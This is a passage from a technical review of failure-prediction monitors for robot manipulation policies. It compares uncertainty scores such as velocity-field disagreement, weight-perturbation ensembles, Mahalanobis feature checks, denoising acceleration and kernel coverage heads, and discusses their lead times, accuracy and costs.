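The uncertainty comes from the part of the network that generates actions by flow matching. For each component of the velocity, it predicts a mean v and a variance σ². If the correct velocity is u, training minimises

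(v − u)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term penalises a small variance where errors are large, and the second penalises a large variance everywhere. The network therefore learns how large its errors usually are in each situation. LM-X carries this variance through the steps that turn noise into an action and averages it over the action's components.

This is mainly aleatoric uncertainty, so it may not be high for an object unlike any in the training data. Lou and colleagues state that their training objective does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

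The monitor tracks the change in uncertainty from one step to the next rather than its level, much as the surgical monitor did after the first movement. It raises an alarm when the change exceeds a threshold three times in a row. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of successful validation rollouts triggered false alarms. They then measured the time from the alarm to the labelled start of the failure for ten failures in each of seven tasks on physical robots.

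| Task | Lead time without pretraining | Lead time with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a tape roll | 0.82 s | 1.85 s |
| Inserting a small part | 0.63 s | 1.39 s |
| Organising tableware | 1.13 s | 1.66 s |
| Folding cloth | 0.95 s | 1.44 s |
| Inserting a battery | 0.94 s | 1.47 s |
| Placing a bottle with two arms | 0.96 s | 1.45 s |
| Placing a bottle with one arm | 1.11 s | 1.54 s |
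| Mean | 0.93 s | 1.54 s |

Both versions had the same design and learned from the same task demonstrations, but only one was first trained on the large dataset. The gain of 0.61 seconds therefore shows the benefit of pretraining. It does not show whether this kind of uncertainty gives earlier warnings than other kinds, and Lou and colleagues did not compare the lead times with those of an ensemble or dropout.

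The main text gives no miss rate, so the means could have the same flaw as monitor B's detection time. A needless alarm early in a rollout that later fails for another reason would also count as a long lead time. In the part-insertion rollout the paper illustrates, a warning appeared while the robot was aiming and again as it began the insertion, then cleared once the part was in the slot. Stopping at every warning would have interrupted an attempt that was going well.

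### How much time a response needs

Whether 1.5 seconds is enough depends on the response to the warning. *PREFAIL* measures this most directly, using a robot arm that carries a loose box on a flat tray at top speed. Once the box starts to slide, even an emergency stop may not save it. *PREFAIL* finds the latest stop that keeps the box on the tray by replaying the same motion, stopping later if the box stayed on in the previous run and earlier if it fell.

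An alarm after that deadline counts as an error, even if the box has not fallen yet. Among timely alarms, later ones score better on the paper's timing measure, because stopping early wastes time. On the physical robot, the alarms came on average 91% to 93% of the way to the deadline. If the deadline were 0.7 seconds into the motion, that would leave about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, enough only for an automatic response.

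Slowing down can work better than stopping. In one physical trial, the box would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a motion planned to take 1.2 seconds. The robot slowed as the predicted risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

A retreat takes longer than a stop, and it must begin while the robot can still let go or back away safely. The recovery that Hung and colleagues tested in simulation, for example, could take more than a second.

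A human takeover is even slower if the person has to notice the alarm, understand the scene and take the controls. If this takes five seconds, a warning 1.5 seconds before the failure would come 3.5 seconds too late for the person to prevent it directly. The warning could still be early enough if the robot stops by itself and the scene is stable while it waits. Stopping would work for an arm about to reach for the wrong cup, but not for one whose grip on a cup is already slipping.

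*AEGIS* (2026) avoids the delay of human intervention by handing control to a stronger policy, which needs too much computation to run all the time. The paper points out that accurate prediction does not imply effective prevention, and that evaluations of monitors designed only to raise alarms don't measure recovery. Lead time is the time available for a response, but testing whether the failure was avoidable requires a trial in which a person or policy intervenes.

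## Ensembles and cheaper substitutes on large generative policies

Computing a failure score takes time, which shortens any warning. The delay hardly matters with a small network, but vision-language-action models (VLAs) have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, and a monitor that runs four copies of one can more than double the time the robot needs to choose its next actions. The size of VLAs also makes deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout harder to apply. Four papers from 2026 propose scores that need less computation.

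### Why the standard methods fit badly

Pretraining every ensemble member separately takes too much compute. Lee and Har note that dropout suits only models trained with it. An engineer could add dropout while fine-tuning a VLA for a particular robot, but none of the four papers reports testing this.

Sampling one policy repeatedly is much easier, but the weights stay the same, so the spread mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. The spread is large for the mug, which is harmless, and can be small for the colander. If the policy happened to learn to go left, every sample goes left, even though no demonstration supports that choice. Only a policy with different weights could show that going right would have fitted the data equally well.

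Ensembles may also behave differently at scale. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that ensemble members disagree less as the networks get wider. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that disagreement also shrinks as language models grow, but more slowly than the epistemic error it doesn't reveal, so an ensemble captures a larger share of the total epistemic error. Whether this also holds for robot actions is unknown.

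### From mutual information to velocity fields

The score that Römer and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is an ensemble method for flow-matching policies. It starts from the mutual information between the action and the weights, written as the models' average KL divergence from the pooled distribution. The pooled distribution is awkward to work with, so the first step replaces it with comparisons between pairs of models. Write pᵢ for the action distribution of model i in an ensemble of M. Because KL divergence is convex in its second argument,

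(1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ (1/M) Σⱼ pⱼ) ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

The average divergence over pairs is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information. The bound can be loose because, with two models, the mutual information never exceeds 1 bit, while the divergence between two distributions has no limit.

Computing even a pairwise divergence directly would require the probability of each sampled action, which is very expensive to obtain from a large flow-matching model. The second step avoids this with an exact formula. Let s run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), let x_s be a partly finished action on the first model's path, and let v₁ and v₂ be the two velocity fields. Then

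KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × E‖v₁(x_s, o) − v₂(x_s, o)‖² ds

In the proof, the divergence is zero at s = 0 because both models start from the same noise. It then grows along the path at a rate that depends on the differences between the models' velocities and between the slopes of their log-densities. For the straight-line paths used in training, the difference in slopes is s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocities, which gives the squared term. The formula is exact for ideal velocity fields and approximate for learned ones.

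The third step replaces the integral with a sum over the points where the policy already evaluates its velocity when it generates an action. In the experiments, the policy generated an action in ten steps. The weight s/(1 − s) rises from 0 at the start to 4 at s = 0.8 and 9 at s = 0.9, the last of these points.

Suppose the action is a single position. For the colander, one model always ends 3 cm to the left of the centre and the other 3 cm to the right. A model that always ends at a has velocity (a − x)/(1 − s) at x, so at the same x the two velocities differ by 6/(1 − s), which is 6 at s = 0 and 30 at s = 0.8. For the mug, both models have learned the same even split between the two sides. Their velocity fields are identical, so the score is zero even though the sampled actions end up on both sides.

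### Two policies from one base model

Römer and colleagues avoid repeated pretraining by fine-tuning one pretrained policy several times on the same data, shuffled differently each time. Most of their tests use only two ensemble members. One controls the robot, and the other only evaluates its own velocity field along the first one's path, so it can't change the outcome of the rollout.

This kind of ensemble is narrower than the original method because its members share their pretrained weights. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, differences in initial weights made networks differ more than differences in data order did. Any mistake learned in pretraining may also remain in every member. The researchers argue that their ensembles don't collapse to a single solution, because disagreement between two members tracked success rates about as well as disagreement within larger ensembles. This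 evidence is indirect, since they didn't measure how different the solutions were.

They also tried to avoid training a second model by using a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution of plausible weights around the trained ones. Applying it to only the last layer of SmolVLA, a 550-million-parameter VLA, still took about five hours per checkpoint. Fine-tuning a second ensemble member took 30 minutes on the same hardware and gave a score that followed task success much more closely.

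### How well velocity-field disagreement detected failures

The failure tests covered three settings. The first was Push-T, the T-block task, with a small policy and no distribution shift. The second was LIBERO-Plus, where SmolVLA attempted ten long tasks under six kinds of change, in 1,800 rollouts. The third was a real arm, on which SmolVLA had to place a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl, and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. It succeeded in 85 of 152 rollouts on the real arm.

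The researchers set every threshold using successful rollouts without the changes. The comparison included the novelty scores logpZO and RND, action-chunk entropy (ACE), and STAC, which compares successive action chunks. The table's first four result columns show balanced accuracy.

| Score | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm | Average | Real arm: failures caught | Real arm: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
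| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 60% | 13% |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 90% | 51% |
| RND | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 98% | 60% |
| ACE | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 22% | 15% |
| STAC | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 4% | 17% |

On average, VFD beat the best alternative by 8 points. Its main strength was avoiding false alarms. Across the three settings, it left 81% of successful rollouts unflagged, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND. Unfamiliar fruit on the table changes the observation without necessarily changing what two trained policies would do.

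On the real arm, the lead was only 3 points. The rates in the table imply that, across the 67 failures and 85 successes, VFD missed about 20 more failures than logpZO but interrupted about 32 fewer successes. At these thresholds, logpZO would have been better for an operator who considers a missed failure more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless interruption. In the drawer task, VFD caught only 30% of failures.

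VFD's alarms on the real arm also came late, on average 51% of the way through the maximum time, compared with 14% for logpZO. Its average lead over logpZO shrinks from 8 points to about 1 when measured by timestep-wise accuracy, which accounts for the delay.

It also had the calibration problem. The target was false alarms in about 10% of successful runs, but the rate on LIBERO-Plus was 34% because the thresholds came from unchanged tasks. Camera changes were the hardest case, with false alarms in 46% of successful runs, and ACE was slightly more accurate there.

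### A second model against noise in the weights

Another experiment on the real-arm rollouts comes closest to comparing an ensemble with dropout on a VLA. Römer and colleagues reduced the computation in stages, finally replacing the second model with a noisy copy of the first. Without monitoring, the policy takes 170 milliseconds to produce an action chunk.

| Models compared | Points on each path | Action chunks sampled | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
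|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned models | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned models | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned models | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two fine-tuned models | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One model and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

Accuracy falls by 10 points from top to bottom. Going from four models to two lowers it by 5 points, and reducing the sampling lowers it by another 3. The remaining 2 points are the difference between using a second fine-tuned model and using a noisy copy with the same sampling. Across three sets of calibration rollouts, the scores for these two options had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, so the experiment does not show a clear difference between them.

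The comparison may make the noise method look better than it is, because the researchers tried about 60 combinations of noise strengths for the two parts of the network and describe no separate rollouts for choosing among them. But accuracy stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 over a fairly wide range of strengths, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting. Too much noise in the vision-language part reduced accuracy to below 0.46, which is worse than chance.

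The gap may be small because noise around one solution captures most of what matters for failure detection, or because two models fine-tuned from the same base are so similar that the second adds little more than noise would. Testing an ensemble with separately pretrained members could distinguish these explanations, but it would require the extra computation that the method is meant to avoid.

The noisy copy avoids training a second model but saves almost no running time, because it still has to process the camera images and instruction itself. Adding noise only to the action-generating part would cut the added time to about 8% of the policy's own running time, but accuracy then reached at most 0.62. The noisy copy's accuracy of 0.68 was also no better than that of logpZO (0.70) or RND (0.69), which need only a small additional network.

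Weight noise resembles dropout in that both create variants of a single trained network, but they differ in how they do so. Consider again a last layer that multiplies features hᵢ by weights wᵢ. Adding independent noise with standard deviation τ to each weight gives an output variance of

τ² Σ hᵢ²

Dropout at rate p gives a variance of p/(1 − p) × Σ (wᵢhᵢ)². If an unfamiliar image strongly activates a feature whose weight is close to zero, the variance under weight noise increases, because a slightly different network might have used that feature. The dropout variance hardly changes, because switching off a feature with so little weight barely affects the output.

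Gal and Ghahramani also argue that dropout training fits the distribution from which the masks are drawn, whereas weight noise is fitted to the data only through the choice of its strength. The researchers drew the noise once and kept it for every rollout, while dropout normally draws new masks on every pass. The 2-point gap makes it plausible that dropout could come close to a two-model ensemble on a VLA, but it was measured with weight noise rather than dropout.

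### Low-rank noise and five opinions

Lee and Har developed weight noise into a complete monitor, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). For a weight matrix W with d inputs, each variant k uses

W_k = W + (σ/√d) A_k B_kᵀ

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, and A_k and B_k are matrices of random numbers with only 64 columns each. The resulting change has low rank, meaning that it can alter the matrix's output in only a few independent directions. This saves memory. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, each variant needs about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. The method works as follows:

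1. Before a rollout, draw four perturbations and keep them until it ends.
2. At each decision, run the original policy and the four variants from the same starting noise.
3. Calculate the variance of each action component across the five action chunks, and average it over the components and time steps.
4. Average this score over the last five decisions and compare it with the threshold.
5. Let the robot execute only the original policy's action chunk.

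Giving all five versions the same starting noise keeps most aleatoric spread out of the score. At the mug, they should usually choose the same side, because the noise largely determines the choice. The robot never acts on a perturbed prediction, so the monitor can't degrade the policy's performance the way sampling may have in the surgical dropout trials.

The researchers tested the method with the VLA π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, another modified version of the LIBERO benchmark. They ran 6,000 rollouts, 500 in each of 12 task groups. The main alternative, repeated sampling, applied the same variance formula to five action chunks that the original policy generated from different starting noise. The table shows the average AUROC for each type of change (four groups each) and for all 12 groups.

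| Score | Objects moved | Surroundings changed | Object appearance changed | All: AUROC | All: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.866 | 0.760 |
| ACE | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.843 | 0.706 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.814 | 0.712 |
| RND | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.736 | 0.630 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.625 | 0.568 |

PFD had a higher AUROC than repeated sampling in all 12 groups, which supports the case for varying the weights. But ACE scored higher than PFD in six groups. Like repeated sampling, ACE samples a single policy with fixed weights, but it measures entropy instead of variance. Most of PFD's average lead over ACE comes from one group, in which the researchers moved the objects in the LIBERO-Object tasks. Without that group, PFD would average 0.886 and ACE 0.880. The choice of how to measure the spread can evidently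 matter about as much as the source of the spread.

That group was also PFD's worst. The policy succeeded in only 21% of rollouts, and PFD's AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.484 for repeated sampling and 0.428 for ACE, both below chance. This may be because VLAs sometimes memorise where objects were in training. In a failure from another group, the robot grasped a bowl correctly but put it where the plate used to be. PFD detected that failure, but small changes to the weights may not alter a strongly memorised movement, in which case all five versions will move to the same wrong place.

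On average, PFD raised alarms 55.7% of the way through a rollout and repeated sampling raised them at 49.3%. Each average excludes the groups in which that method's score did badly, using the same limits as the FIPER paper. The two averages therefore cover different groups and don't establish which method raises alarms earlier.

Increasing the number of perturbed copies from one to four raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.866. The strength of the noise mattered far more. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT. For π0.5 on a physical robot, the best value was 0.1, and raising it to 0.3 reduced the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.400. Finding the best value took 30 labelled rollouts, including 10 failures. PFD therefore needs no training, but it did need failure data in these experiments, and a noise setting from one robot may be useless on another.

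The physical test used an arm that had learned from 50 demonstrations to put a green cup in a box. The researchers then gave it a black cup and recorded 30 successes and 20 failures.

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| PFD | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.822 | 0.733 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| ACE | 0.716 | 0.725 |

RND, which had performed poorly in simulation, ranked first. Lee and Har suggest that with a single task in a fixed workspace, unfamiliar features may coincide more closely with failure. The order of the other methods is uncertain because, with 50 rollouts, the standard error of PFD's AUROC is about 0.06, as large as its lead over repeated sampling.

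### Two checks on an unmodified policy

Another approach, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), leaves the policy's weights unchanged and adds almost no computation. It combines a check on the policy's internal features with a check on its plans, and raises an alarm when either exceeds its threshold.

The feature check looks at the last layer before the actions. After fine-tuning, the researchers pass all the demonstrations through the policy once, which takes about an hour, and record the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features. In use, the score for a new feature vector f is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

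(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This measures distance in units of normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 from the mean adds 16 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 4. The features also depend on the random noise from which the policy starts, so the researchers compute them from one fixed noise sample. Only the observation can then change the score. They use a separate mean and covariance for each future step in the action chunk and take the largest distance.

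This score uses only one model, but it is related to epistemic uncertainty. If the last layer were a Bayesian linear regression, the uncertainty in its output would grow with almost the same expression. Unlike the last-layer dropout formula, the score depends explicitly on the training data, through Σ.

The plan check compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, as STAC does, but uses one sample from each instead of many. It divides the mismatch by the range of the planned movement, so a 5 mm mismatch scores 0.5 during a 10 mm movement and 0.05 during a 100 mm movement. Heavy smoothing over time prevents a single change of plan from raising an alarm.

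Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus and on six physical tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts per policy on each physical task. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the monitor catches more failures. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random one scores the share of rollouts that fail. The physical results in the table are averages over the six tasks. Diffusion loss measures how badly the policy reconstructs its own actions from noisy copies.

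| Score | Physical: X-VLA | Physical: π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus: X-VLA | LIBERO-Plus: π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL (either check) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Plan check alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Feature check alone | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ACE | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The researchers conclude that only the combination of the two checks is reliable across tasks, but by these averages the plan check alone did at least as well. The feature check did help on some tasks, such as the drawer task, where it beat the plan check with both policies. It tends to catch policies that keep repeating the same failed attempt, which the plan check can miss because their plans can be perfectly consistent. It also tends to raise alarms earlier. With X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, adding it reduced the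 measure of detection delay from 0.27 to 0.18.

The combined monitor increased the time per action chunk by 2.2% for X-VLA and 1.3% for π0.5. The alternatives in the table each used 32 samples and were too slow for live control, so the researchers could only run them afterwards on recorded rollouts. But the plan check needs overlapping chunks, so it can't monitor a policy that executes each chunk to the end, as π0.5 did in the tests by Lee and Har.

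### Bends in the path from noise to action

The score in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs no additional model evaluations because it uses the velocities that a flow-matching policy already computes to generate each action.

At each point, an ideal velocity field aims at the average of all the actions that could still result from there. If only one action is possible, this target never moves, and the policy travels from noise to action in a straight line at constant speed. If several actions are possible, the target moves as the policy commits to one of them, and the path bends or changes speed. The score, denoising acceleration, adds up the changes in velocity and divides by the average speed. For p steps,

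accel = p × Σ‖v_t − v_{t−1}‖ / Σ‖v_t‖

Suppose a policy takes four steps. If its velocity is (10, 0) throughout, the score is 0. If the velocity is (10, 0) for two steps and then (6, 8) for two, the speed stays at 10, but the velocity changes once, by a vector of length 8.9. The score is then 4 × 8.9 / 40 = 0.89.

The researchers resampled actions from the same observations to check whether bending reflects the spread of possible actions. The rank correlation between the spread and the score was positive in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.38 to 0.83. Leaving out the last few steps usually raised the correlation, because numerical errors grow near the end of the path.

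In theory, the score measures aleatoric uncertainty, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, so it should also be high for the mug. They also observed chaotic, sharply curved paths for unfamiliar inputs, but report this only as an observation that their theorems do not explain.

To detect failures, they kept a running total of how far each score exceeded its normal level and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. They compared nine scores this way, using four VLAs on two simulated benchmarks and π0.5 on a two-armed robot that sorted medical supplies. The table gives the share of failures caught at a target false alarm rate of 10%. Straightness is the direct distance from noise to action divided by the length of the path taken.

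| Score | Simulation (average of 8 settings) | Physical robot | Average of all 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | 66% | 94% | 69% |
| Straightness | 64% | 72% | 65% |
| SAFE | 67% | 38% | 64% |
| ACE | 55% | 79% | 58% |
| STAC | 60% | 38% | 57% |
| FIPER | 55% | 77% | 57% |
| Diffusion loss | 52% | 77% | 55% |
| logpZO | 41% | 89% | 46% |
| RND | 40% | 85% | 45% |

The overall lead over SAFE, the probe trained on labelled failures, comes entirely from the physical robot tests, where SAFE had only three successes and three failures to learn from. In simulation, where it had 16 of each, SAFE was marginally better. Even so, a by-product of normal operation matched a trained probe and beat methods that sample 32 action chunks per decision. STAC caught only 6% of failures in one setting, which lowered its average. The policy in that setting executed whole chunks, leaving no overlap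 for STAC to compare.

The researchers report that alarms came 17 to 34 action chunks before the end of a failed simulated rollout. Those rollouts ran until the time limit, so the figures don't measure how long before the mistake an alarm came. In one example, the score rose only after a pitcher had slipped from the gripper. A running total also favours long rollouts, as STAC's original threshold does. This may have improved the results for every score in the table. The 48 physical failures came from deliberate disturbances, such as pulling away a tray or covering a camera.

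In the camera test, a person called to help could also have used separate scores for the two arms to decide which to check first. The researchers could calculate these scores because each arm has its own action components. When they covered the left wrist camera, the left arm's total passed its threshold after 1.2 seconds and the right arm's only after 16.5 seconds.

In theory, the score can miss uncertainty because it follows only one path. If the starting noise happens to lie in the wrong direction, that path can be straight even though other paths would end in quite different actions. This is unlikely to happen many times in a row, because the policy draws new noise at every decision. Precise tasks are more of a problem in practice. A robot can fail to press a small microwave button because of an error too slight to stand out from normal variation.

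Confident mistakes are even harder to detect. In one missed failure, the robot misinterpreted its instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one. The path was nearly straight, and Rao and colleagues think resampling the action would not have helped because the error arose in the part of the network that interprets the instruction. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that ignores its instruction or confidently stops. A second model could expose such a mistake if it had learned to interpret the instruction differently, but the main experiments in these two papers don't include an ensemble.

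## Whether uncertainty predicts failure or only missing training data

A policy usually fails at tasks for which it has no demonstrations, so a score that only detected missing data would appear to predict failure in a test that mixes tasks with and without demonstrations. The same score would be little help in predicting the failures of a robot that attempts one well-demonstrated task a thousand times and fails fifty times. One of the strongest results for ensembles comes from a mixed test.

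Römer and colleagues (2026) computed velocity-field disagreement (VFD) on the first camera frames, before the robot moved. For each of ten long LIBERO tasks, they averaged VFD over the available starting scenes and compared the average with the policy's success rate. With the sign reversed so that 1 is best, the rank correlation was 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, a larger policy that also learns to predict future camera images. For each policy, VFD ranked the tasks better than any other score they tried. They concluded that VFD strongly indicates how difficult a task is for the policy, although some scenes may "look simple" and still be hard, for example because of complex contact.

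The ten tasks differed in training data as well as difficulty. The researchers deliberately started with training data for only three of them, to give the policy different levels of competence. They then added a few randomly chosen demonstrations in each of 15 rounds and averaged the correlations over the rounds.

### A score that measures only coverage

Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment in October 2026, using the original code, and added a score that needs no second policy. Their kernel-variance head measures how well the training demonstrations cover a scene:

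1. Pass the first observation of every training demonstration through the trained policy and record the policy's internal features.
2. Rescale the features so that distances count in units of normal variation, much as VLA-FAIL's feature check does.
3. Compute the similarity between a new observation z and each recorded observation z′:

   k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

4. Combine the similarities into a score:

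   u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

The similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by ℓ. k(Z, z) lists the similarities between the new observation and the recorded ones, K holds the similarities among the recorded ones, and λ is a small constant. The result is the variance of a Gaussian process.

Suppose λ is 0.001 and the only demonstration is a distance ℓ from the new scene. The similarity is 0.61 and the score is 1 − 0.61²/1.001 = 0.63. Adding a second demonstration at the same distance on the opposite side lowers the score to 0.35. Adding an exact copy of the first demonstration instead leaves the score at 0.63, because K accounts for the overlap. The score is close to 1 far from all demonstrations and about 0.001 at a demonstration itself.

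The formula doesn't include actions or outcomes, so the score would be just as low in a familiar scene where the policy always failed.

Keller and colleagues tested two versions. The backbone head uses features from the part of the policy that processes images and language. The decoder head uses features from just before the action, so it has to repeat most of the action generation. The table gives averages over three training runs and two checkpoints, one before the researchers added any demonstrations and one after ten rounds of adding them. The times are for scoring 500 starting scenes.

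| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task success | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone head | 1 | 0.77 | 0.8 min |
| Decoder head | 1 | 0.75 | 8.9 min |
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 38.8 min |
| Entropy of a bell curve fitted to both policies' actions | 2 | 0.66 | 13.8 min |
| Distance between the two policies' actions | 2 | 0.56 | – |
| Action-chunk entropy (ACE) | 1 | 0.43 | – |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | – | 0.82 | – |

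The backbone head matched VFD in about a fiftieth of the time. Training the ensemble's second policy also took about four hours of computing, and updating it took another 35 minutes each round.

### Counting demonstrations

The last row of the table is a reference that ignores the scene and ranks tasks by their number of demonstrations in the training data. It predicted success at least as well as any of the scores. At the earlier checkpoint, its rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.83 for VFD. The policy at that checkpoint succeeded in 70% to 88% of rollouts on the three tasks with demonstrations and almost always failed on the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups would have done well.

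Keller and colleagues also correlated each of nine scores with the count. Scores that correlated more strongly with the count also predicted success better. Across the scores, the correlation between these two measures was above 0.99 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.94 after ten rounds.

ACE is an example of how a score can benefit from this even if it mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. The sampled actions happened to spread more widely on the seven tasks without demonstrations, and ACE's correlation with success was 0.72. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, that correlation had fallen to 0.15. VFD's correlation fell less, from 0.83 to 0.66.

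VFD may still be a good measure of epistemic uncertainty. More relevant data should reduce that uncertainty, so a good score should track the count. Using the count instead would require someone to label each task, which isn't possible for scenes that nobody anticipated. But VFD's correlation with success doesn't show that it detects difficulty beyond missing data. Missing data may also explain the results for X-VLA and FastWAM, since both policies started from the same split of tasks, but Keller and colleagues tested only SmolVLA.

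Recognising missing data helps in choosing which demonstrations to collect. After 75 requests, SmolVLA succeeded in 54.7% of rollouts with random selection, 61.9% with VFD and 65.7% with the backbone head. Part of the gain may come from avoiding repeats, because the procedure allowed requests for demonstrations the policy already had. Random selection produced 46 new demonstrations on average, compared with 69 for VFD and 75 for the backbone head.

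### Telling starts apart within a task

A monitor for a robot that does only one task has to distinguish starts that lead to success from starts that lead to failure, and the count doesn't help with that. Keller and colleagues ran SmolVLA three times from each of 50 starts per task. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the AUROC for failure within a task was 0.61 for the decoder head, 0.57 for the backbone head and 0.55 for VFD. VFD was barely better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.60.

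One reason is that the same start often led to different outcomes. The researchers split the variance of success and failure into three parts.

| Source of variation | Before adding demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Different starts of the same task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Repeats of the same start | about a fifth | about 44% |

SmolVLA generates each action chunk from fresh random noise, so it may grasp an object on one attempt and miss it on the next. No score computed from the first frame can predict that difference. Since about half the rollouts succeeded, the 44% share implies that two attempts from the same start ended differently about 22% of the time.

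Other policies may be more consistent. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, doesn't sample its actions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran it twice from the same 500 starts, and only 4% of the outcomes differed. However, it succeeded in up to 97% of rollouts in their tests, which leaves little room for outcomes to differ.

Noise doesn't fully explain the weak results within tasks. If a policy fails 80% of the time from half the starts and 20% of the time from the rest, about a third of the variance within the task comes from the starts, as in the experiment after ten rounds. A score that ranked those starts perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.80, well above 0.61. The two kinds of score also ranked starts differently within tasks. At the earlier checkpoint, the rank correlation between VFD and the backbone head was 0.81 across all starts but only about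 0.26 within tasks.

The same two sources of variation affect trials on physical robots. According to Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, if an experimenter tries each of K setups J times, the variance of the average success rate is

(σ² + B/J) / K

where σ² comes from differences between setups and B from repeating the same one. With SmolVLA's proportions within a task, 30 setups tried once each give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and ten setups tried three times each give about 10. New setups are therefore better for estimating a success rate. But testing whether a score ranks setups correctly also takes repeats, because a single failure could mean either a hard setup or bad luck.

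### Controlled changes to the input

LIBERO's standard starting states differ little within a task, so they give a monitor few visible signs of trouble. Keller and colleagues therefore trained new SmolVLA policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks and tested them with 12 deliberate changes to the inputs. These included rewording instructions, dimming the light, adding image noise, moving a camera, covering the target object, blanking the wrist camera and falsifying the reported gripper position. They tested the changes from ten starting states per task, alongside the unchanged starting states.

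The AUROC for predicting failure within a task rose to 0.79 for the decoder head, 0.76 for the backbone head and 0.75 for VFD. Uncertainty can therefore predict more than which tasks lack demonstrations, since the number of demonstrations per task is constant within a task and would score 0.5.

The size of the improvement depends on the changes the researchers chose. With a blank wrist camera, the policy failed every time, and all three scores detected the blank image perfectly. Results for a robot that meets only small variations would probably be closer to those on the standard starts.

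### Harmless changes and damaging ones

The researchers also measured how well each score distinguished changed first frames from unchanged ones, regardless of how the rollout ended. Changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce the success rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. The table shows three changes that were easy to detect and harmful to performance. The policy succeeded in 79% of rollouts from unchanged starts.

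| Change | Detection AUROC: decoder head | Detection AUROC: VFD | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera blank | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 1.00 | 0.95 | 13% |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 0.99 | 0.92 | 27% |

There were exceptions in both directions. Mild image noise caused no observed drop in success, yet a separate head using only the wrist camera detected it with an AUROC of 0.82. Among the changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure.

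Some changes to the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 points, although the decoder head detected them only moderately well. Its detection AUROC was 0.82 for moving the target by 10 cm, 0.80 for placing another object beside the target and 0.66 for rotating the target by 90°, compared with 0.69, 0.65 and 0.59 for VFD. A likely reason for the mismatch is that a small shift of the target barely changes the image but greatly changes the movement the robot needs to make.

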